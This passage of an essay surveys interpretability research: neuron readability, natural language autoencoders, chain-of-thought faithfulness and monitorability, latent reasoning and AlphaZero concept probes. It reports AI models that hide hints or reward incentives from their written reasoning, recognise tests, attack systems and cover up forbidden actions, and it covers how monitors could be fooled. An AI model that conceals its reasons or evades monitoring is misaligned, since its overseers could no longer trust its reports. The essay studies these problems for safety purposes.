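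The graphs also don't explain attention. A transformer has attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons. The replacement model replaces only the neurons. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as given, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the attention layers moved it there.

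Each graph concerns one prompt. The Dallas example shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered one geography question, and we can reasonably guess that it answers similar questions in a similar way. The same researchers also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. They found that it represented a rhyme word such as "rabbit" before starting the line that would end with it, but they found this in only about half of the poems. Either the model plans only some of the time or the dictionary lacks features for some of the planned words, and researchers can't tell which using this method.

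### Are neurons readable after all?

All of this work assumes that the neurons themselves are too tangled to interpret individually. Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, withdrew it in October 2026. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its main examples of superposition, including one he had helped to find in 2019. In that example, an image network seemed to store information about cars in unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron recovers it.

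He blames the messiness of early image networks mostly on their design. In InceptionV1, the network that early researchers studied most, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. When he retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them did. He thinks many neurons that still look polysemantic began with one meaning and extended it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the combination arbitrary.

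Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. Cammarata also warns that his estimate depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single job.

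Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give another reason why neurons looked harder to interpret than they are. As with multiplication modulo 113, part of the apparent disorder came from how people had arranged the evidence. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron active, while Shone and Dunlap asked what the neuron then adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for questions about password-cracking software and about the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated. In both cases it made the model more likely to say "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most 1% of the time.

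*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they will be active. In one test, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest.

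These findings are compatible. If Cammarata is right, people already have words for most of what neurons do, so the main obstacle is still the length of the explanation rather than unfamiliar concepts. An investigator may have to combine thousands of readable contributions to account for one token, and the number rises as models grow. Even readable parts can be hard to explain, as in Letovsky and Soloway's experiment, where all the programmers could read the line that set a variable to zero but several didn't know why it was there.

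testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies to the same work by going back to what interpretability was for. Its founders hoped to anticipate problems that had not yet appeared, including behaviour outside anything in the training data. People label a neuron from the text they have tried it on. An accurate label for ordinary text is weaker evidence about a situation that nobody has tried.

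### Can explanation keep pace?

In 2025, Amodei wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability research was on the right track. He compared its goal to a highly accurate MRI scanner for AI models. But he also thought that AI itself was further ahead and advancing very fast, so on his account interpretability might well not catch up in time.

The pessimistic argument is that a more complex model takes more work to explain because it has more parts and interactions, and that each new generation replaces the model researchers had just begun to understand. The Gemma 3 figures give this some support. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page accompanying a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says attempts to understand AI internals are still "in their infancy".

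However, AI agents now do much of the work of explaining models. Cammarata recommends running experiments with large numbers of agents, and Tigges and colleagues used agents to write and test descriptions of neurons. If the advances that produce larger models also make these agents cheaper to run, the cost of explaining a neuron may fall faster than the number of neurons rises. The remaining bottleneck would be human readers, who can't read millions of descriptions, however accurate they are.

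The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger against explaining everything in a model than against explaining a particular behaviour. To find out why a model answered a certain question in Russian, investigators need only the parts that caused it to do so, though they might need the complete description to rule out every dangerous behaviour. The large interpretability teams have since moved towards narrower questions like the first.

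### Two teams change course

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network, runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would now choose problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, use whatever method works on them, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the eventual problem. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also expressed doubts about the team's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. His first example of influential work was a practical study of one model, in which Anthropic examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

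A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics and evolution. One reply, based on the team's own argument, is that a seventeenth-century physicist had no deadline, whereas someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has reason to prefer a partial answer now.

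Anthropic's team, which had produced the Dallas graph, followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Because a complete account has proven difficult, the team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey gives other reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text may catch fewer faults. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate what was happening inside the models at the time.

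Both announcements are evidence that full explanation is slower and harder than these teams had hoped. They are weak evidence that it is impossible, since a lack of time would have led to the same decision. Anthropic's announcement came less than two months after Cammarata, at the company Goodfire, declared the outlook for studying mechanisms far better than he had feared. Both views may be right if researchers can interpret neurons but complete explanations are still too long to be worth assembling.

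### Translating activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Their output is itself complicated, and a trained researcher has to interpret it. Several newer tools produce words directly.

The Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic's 2026 study of a "global workspace" in language models, a term from brain science for information that many separate processes can use at once. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many such tables, taken from many positions in a text, into a single conversion for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Researchers use this conversion to read concepts that the model represents partway through its computation, such as an intermediate step that never appears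 in the answer. Because some positions contribute mostly noise, Ayonrinde and Lindsey built a version that sorts the model's activity into clusters and largely discards the noisy ones. It recovered intermediate steps more reliably in their tests, though they present the result as preliminary.

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer, in full sentences, questions about the activity inside another model. The training requires questions with known answers. For example, researchers can record a model's activity after it has read some hidden instructions and then ask the oracle what the instructions were. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that researchers can train an oracle only on cases where they already know what the activity contains, and then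 have to hope that it will also be right about the cases where they don't.

Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no known answers. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activity from one layer at one point in a text and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activity from them. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The rationale is that the paragraphs must contain much of the information in the activity if it can be rebuilt from them.

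The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activity would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on ordinary text summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. So the text still leaves out between a fifth and two fifths of the variation, and nobody knows how much of that matters to what the model does.

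### How accurate are the translations?

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could develop a private code, such as one that hides information in the punctuation of ordinary-looking English. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

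The researchers also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. They returned to the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, and again found signs of a planned rhyme at the end of the first line. They then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activity, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activity at that point. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the resulting lines were odd.

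Another experiment avoids the objection that adding anything connected with mice will make a model more likely to write "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a hint that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers, so its effect must have come through the model's representation of what the hint meant.

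The descriptions also contain many invented details. For example, the verbaliser's description of a text about Korean historical records wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have nothing against which to check claims about what the model was considering.

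Indirect tests can help there. The researchers wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test without saying so in its output. They reasoned that signs of this should be more common in real tests than in ordinary use, and rarer when a test is made more realistic. Both predictions held. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and in both the user had been discussing how to design tests.

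Researchers use the descriptions to get ideas, which they then check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph confirmed this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question.

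### One learned system explaining another

One objection to a natural language autoencoder is that it uses two networks nobody understands to explain a third. The verbaliser has as many weights as the model it describes, and its mistakes can sound just as convincing as its correct claims. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, also worries that if companies rewarded a model in training whenever its translated activity looked harmless, the model could learn to produce activity that translates into harmless-looking text, and the tool would no longer be useful for catching problems.

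The objection is serious but limited, because people can test a prediction without understanding the system that produced it. The replacement model behind the Dallas graph is also a learned system, and nobody followed step by step the training that produced its 30 million features. The Dallas account was credible because putting in California produced Sacramento. The same kind of evidence is available for a translation.

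A translation gives a different kind of knowledge from a graph. The Dallas graph has steps, so a reader can follow how one leads to the next. According to the description of the couplet, the model plans to use "rabbit", but the description doesn't explain how the model arrived at that word or how it will steer the line towards it. Someone with only the description knows part of what the model represents at one moment, which can be enough to catch a model misleading its users. But most of the explanation is missing by the standard of the programmers who had to link each piece of code to its purpose. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

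The history of these tools looks a lot like the pattern Sutton described. Researchers began by examining neurons by hand, then moved on to sparse autoencoders, which learn their features but still assume that activity is a sum of a few directions. Natural language autoencoders drop that assumption. They rely on a general model trained by reinforcement learning, and their reconstruction score keeps rising with more training. Cammarata's essay fits the pattern less well because he argues that people should return to studying the neurons themselves, though he wants AI agents to do most of the work.

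A chess program can play more games and count its wins, but no computer can count how often a person has understood something. The natural language autoencoder optimises reconstruction instead, and as training went on, its writing got worse and its false claims did not become less frequent. More computation will improve whatever the score measures, so a better explainer would need a score closer to understanding. One possible score is whether an investigator who has the explanation can find a fault deliberately planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind with AI agents as the investigators, and agents with the translations found the cause of the fault more often than those without.

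## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Anyone who knows English can read a chain of thought without special tools for interpreting the model's internals. On hard problems, the text often shows real steps towards the answer. But models also leave out things that changed their answers, and the newest models can do much more than earlier ones without writing anything down.

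### Why models write their working in words

Much of the text that a language model first learns to predict shows people working things out, in solved exercises, arguments and forum threads, so the model can already imitate written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the training that follows as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". Reinforcement learning then starts from human language and strengthens whatever reasoning tends to end in a right answer.

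The text also serves as memory. A language model writes one token per pass through its layers. During a pass, it can use its activity on earlier tokens, but a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token. This limits how many steps a model can take without writing something down when each step depends on the one before.

Suppose a network can do two steps of a calculation per pass, and the task is to start with 3 and then double it and add 1, eight times over. Without writing, the network gets only as far as 15. If it writes 15, the next pass can start from there and reach 63, and two more passes reach 255 and 1,023. The working then shows 15, 63 and 255, which are intermediate results the network needed to reach its answer. But a network that had learned a shortcut (add 1, multiply by 256, subtract 1) could give 1,023 immediately, and it would not need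 any working it wrote.

Whether a model must write out its reasoning to solve a problem therefore depends on the model as well as the problem. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models solve competition mathematics without writing out any working. It measures this as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), called the model's apparent ability to solve such problems "entirely in its head" extremely concerning.

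### Planted hints

Researchers can change something in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it, even without a full account of the internal computation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and counted how often reasoning models mentioned using them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical experiment. A model answers a multiple-choice question, say with B. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, which they picked at random from the other options. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to D, because the hint seems to have changed its answer. If the model switches on 40 questions and its written reasoning mentions the professor on 8 of them, it scores 20%.

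Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned the hint that had prompted their answer in only about 1 to 20% of cases, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). In the other cases, the chain of thought contained an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look at D again, find an argument for it and change its answer because of that argument. Its written reasoning would then be incomplete but not false. This seems a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of dishonesty, but a reader who wants to know why the answer changed still needs to know about the hint.

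Scores also vary between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion weights. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's score better than size did. These figures can't show that models have improved since Chen's study, because both the models and the tests differed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that comparison used only one type of hint.

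### Damaging the working

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by altering it and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* reports that researchers have done this with Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. In the doubling example, they could replace 63 with 62. A network that relies on the text would continue from 62 and answer 1,007. If it still answered 1,023, it must have got the answer some other way.

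Such experiments suggest that how faithful the text is depends on the model, the task and the structure of the working. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a 2026 experiment in which corrupting a step affected the answer less the later the step came, and had no effect from about 70 to 85% of the way through. In the last part of the text, the model may therefore be explaining an answer it has already reached.

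Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that no single test is enough because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. It can justify an answer the model had already reached, which planted hints are good at revealing. It can also act as scaffolding, when the model needs the extra computation from writing more tokens but the words don't describe that computation. Damaging the text helps detect this. The wording could also carry a coded meaning, which researchers can test for by paraphrasing the text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their translations.

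### What the text shows in current models

OpenAI now tests each major model for monitorability, meaning how well an observer can work out what the model is doing. The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's chain of thought and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer or which theorems a solution used. The score is essentially the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

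By this measure, Astra's written reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the gap arises because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so they often leave out the evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, most of the difference disappeared at the longer lengths. A smaller part of the gap arises because what Astra does write is less faithful.

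A set of health questions shows that smaller part. OpenAI made a change to the questions that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning gave what looked like independent reasons for them. Chen and colleagues saw much the same thing with planted hints. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, even though Sol's written reasoning revealed more about it.

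Other companies also report mixed results. Davies and Bearman find that Anthropic's tests consistently detect some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning is still legible and informative. The companies measure different things in different ways, so nobody can rank the models from these reports. Davies and Bearman also cite an outside evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who make "a positive case for faithfulness", in the words of their title, because models' explanations help people predict the models' behaviour.

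Most people outside the companies that develop these models can't read the raw text of their reasoning. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. The UK AI Security Institute had to work partly with summaries of Astra's reasoning, and on some long simulated tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

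### A useful but fragile source of information

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They argued that models which "think" in human language give people an unusual opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, as it does with every other known oversight method. Their main warning was that the opportunity might not last, so developers should consider how their decisions would affect it.

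Later events have supported both halves of this position. When OpenAI's agents took part in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, no monitor was reading their reasoning. OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running. On fragility, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

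One cause is scaling itself. Developers judge a newly pre-trained model partly by its perplexity, which measures how uncertain its predictions of the next token are. A perplexity of 8 means that the predictions are as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Pre-training directly aims to lower perplexity. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures.

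OpenAI predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It acknowledges that its measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Astra's short and empty chains of thought suggest that models with less need to write out their reasoning may write less, although a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write.

### When only the answer counts

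When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, the model's written reasoning matters only as a way to reach that answer. This training does not directly encourage misleading reasoning, but it also does nothing to preserve remarks that would help a human reader without helping the model.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which standard training of this type reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline.

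Developers also want shorter reasoning because every token costs money. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with less text. Another model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer) and for legibility (whether an unaided person could understand it). The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so ratings of 4 and 1 give a score of 2. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 training steps, a real decline that still left the text mostly complete and readable.

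The wording of leading models' reasoning has also changed. Schoen and colleagues, cited by Davies and Bearman, observed reasoning models departing from standard English and using words in ways that people find unnatural. A sample of GPT-5.5's reasoning in OpenAI's system card begins "We need answer multiple choice", which is clumsy but clear. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could generally follow the text but found more unclear phrases, and it had preliminary evidence that legibility gets worse later in long tasks. OpenAI's report on a case of agent misbehaviour included "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own words.

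Some of the odd phrases are probably jargon that would make sense with more context. The shorthand seen so far is a long way from the unreadable private language that many people fear the drift will lead to, and nobody has reported such a language in a leading model.

### Rewarding the text itself

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good, or penalising reasoning that looks bad, may change what it writes without changing how it behaves. Dubach saw the same problem in rewarding harmless-looking translations. Davies and Bearman cite experiments by Baker and colleagues as evidence for this risk, and OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

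OpenAI accidentally broke this policy by grading the reasoning text of several models during some of their training, including GPT-5.4 Instant but not GPT-5.5. Although experiments show that such grading can do harm, OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, which had received only a modest amount of it. OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused.

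### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model could also stop using words for its intermediate steps. When a network writes a token, it reduces the thousands of numbers in its last layer to one choice from its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits of information. A list of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold about 65,000 bits, although a network would not use all of that capacity.

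Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built a system called Coconut that skips the reduction. It feeds the last layer's activity straight back in as the next input. In the doubling example, the network would pass on the activity that would have produced "63" without writing the number. Hao and colleagues found that a single vector can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them in parallel before choosing one. Coconut beat ordinary chains of thought on certain logic problems that require a lot of search.

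*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares Coconut with a successor called CODI, which learns from a model that writes out its reasoning. Training pushes CODI's internal activity to match that model's at chosen steps, in the hope that CODI's hidden reasoning will take on the same step-by-step structure. The comparison used networks with at most about 4 billion weights, which is very small by current standards.

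Another design, the looped transformer, keeps the chain of thought but sends activity through the same layers several times before writing each token. A network that managed two doubling steps per pass would manage all eight in four loops, without writing 15, 63 or 255. News reports in September 2026 said that Astra works this way, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed it. Several safety researchers interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) were less worried about Astra's own readability than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the steps at all.

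Davies and Bearman know of no leading model confirmed to reason in vectors instead of text. A shift away from words in the strongest systems is therefore still a prediction, though a plausible one, because it might make a company's models faster and more capable. If it happened, people would have to rely on tools for reading internal activity, such as the translations into text that Anthropic already uses, which include invented details. A vector can also hold several half-formed options at once, and there may be no natural sentence that expresses them together.

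### Training models to write for readers

Researchers have also tried to train models to write more readable solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a training game that uses grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. The prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts its solution, provided the solution is correct in rounds where the prover is "helpful" or wrong in rounds where it is "sneaky". The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions and repeat the game.

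The sneaky prover is there to make the verifier hard to fool. Without it, the helpful prover could succeed by writing in any style the verifier tended to accept. As the game went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate. People with limited time to check each solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same process also produced a model that was better at misleading them.

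The helpful prover's accuracy improved relative to its own starting point. A prover that has to convince a small verifier can't use arguments the verifier is unable to assess, so it will probably end up less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. The difference may be small on school problems, but where the best argument is beyond the verifier, the prover could lose most of what makes a strong model valuable.

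Kirchner and colleagues improved how easily solutions can be checked, which is different from faithfulness. A solution can be clear, correct and easy to check and still have little to do with how the model found it, just as a textbook proof leaves out the author's false starts. Such a solution is good enough for someone who wants to know whether the answer is right, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that the model had an unstated motive.

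Anwar and colleagues come closer to that problem with a reward based on mutual information, which here means how much a person who knows the question would learn about the output from also seeing the chain of thought. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for one of them is

(1/length) × log [ probability of the output given its own chain of thought / average probability of that output given each of the chains of thought ]

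Suppose there are four chains of thought, and an output has a probability of 0.9 given its own and 0.1 given each of the other three. Its average probability is 0.3, so its own chain of thought makes it 3 times as likely as the average. The reward is the logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1, divided by the length of the output. If the chains of thought were so vague that the output had a probability of 0.3 given any of them, the ratio would be 1 and the reward 0. The training also limits how far the link between a given text and its output can change, which discourages the model from giving old words new private meanings. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to write text that satisfies one.

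The researchers applied this to the version of GPT-OSS-120B they had trained to write less. The table shows how much of the lost readability returned and how much of the reduction in length remained. MMLU-Pro is a broad set of exam questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Test | Original score | Score after compression | Lost score recovered | Saving in length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
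| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved, and the measured drawback was longer text. The gain in readability was smallest on AIME, the mathematics test, where a reader might most want to see the steps. Another model scored how well a person could follow the reasoning, so a test with human readers would be more convincing.

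Mutual information alone also can't distinguish a real reason from an invented one, because a chain of thought that makes up a reason for answer D and then announces D predicts the output perfectly. But Anwar and colleagues report that the gains came with better faithfulness, and that the text more often affected the final answer after the training. This is encouraging evidence that developers can slow the loss of readable reasoning if they are willing to pay for the extra tokens.

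## Can people learn what superhuman game-playing systems have discovered?

A game-playing program doesn't write out reasons for its moves, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to study the moves or the network that produced them. Programs built by general learning methods passed the best human players at Go in 2016 and then came to dominate chess. Both games are among Sutton's main examples. Researchers have since looked for human ideas inside one of these programs, taught some of its unfamiliar ideas to grandmasters, and measured how professionals' play changed.

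### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone. It uses a separate network for each game, and the network trained for chess can't play Go well (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). Each network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

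A search then tests the network's initial assessment by exploring continuations. At each position, it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, and have had few visits. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet queen move 5%. The search explores mostly the capture at first. If it finds strong replies to the capture, the capture's average value drops and the search visits the queen move more often. AlphaZero then plays the move that the search visited most.

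Training makes the network imitate the search. AlphaZero plays against itself, and its weights change after each batch of positions so as to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the value the network predicted, *p* is the network's probability for a move, and π is the share of the search's visits that the move received. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.) If the network predicted 0.4 and AlphaZero went on to win, the first part is 0.36. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visits. Next time, the network will suggest the queen move sooner, so the search can start from a better guess.

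After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program whose evaluation rules people had written and tuned. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

That still adds up to almost five million positions in the minute it had for each move. In one sense, the reason for a move is this whole tree of variations: the move leads to good positions against the replies the search tried, and the alternatives turn out worse. A player can sometimes summarise the tree, for example when Black loses the queen in every branch. But if the branches turn out well for many different reasons, there may be no short summary. The values at the ends of the branches also come from the network, which outputs them without an explanation.

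### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) tested whether the network had developed concepts that chess players would recognise. It defined a concept as a rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took many concepts from Stockfish's evaluation and wrote 116 more.

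For each concept, the researchers trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, to predict the concept's value. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games for training and tested the probes on other positions. They did this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. A probe might succeed only because a concept is easy to read off the board, so they also trained probes on the raw board and on the activations of an untrained network.

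The trained network did much better than either for many concepts. Predictions typically stayed poor for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then improved quickly. In a 2021 version of the study, McGrath and colleagues reported that early in training AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on material (the value of the pieces on the board), and that king safety and piece mobility became important much later. Chess teachers tend to introduce these ideas in a similar order.

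AlphaZero trained without human games, so it can't have learned these concepts by imitation. The tiny network that adds numbers by rotating around a circle had already shown that training can produce a human idea nobody supplied. AlphaZero shows that this can also happen in a system that plays better than any person.

A probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. The probes also covered only AlphaZero's network, not its search. Some of Stockfish's concepts, including its measure of threats, became harder to predict from the network as AlphaZero got stronger. This may be because AlphaZero had developed a better measure. In the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's overall score for White, White could capture the black queen. The network seems to have already taken the capture into account, while Stockfish's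 formula still counted the queen.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in another network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to about 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18, where 50% is no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the network's processing becomes increasingly "alien" in its deeper layers.

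That conclusion seems too strong. The last layers have to turn a position into a move, and they may drop information that is no longer needed. McGrath and colleagues considered that AlphaZero's later layers might be choosing a move or might be computing something outside the researchers' list of concepts. A probe for a known concept can't tell these apart.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

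Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The disagreements pointed to things that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

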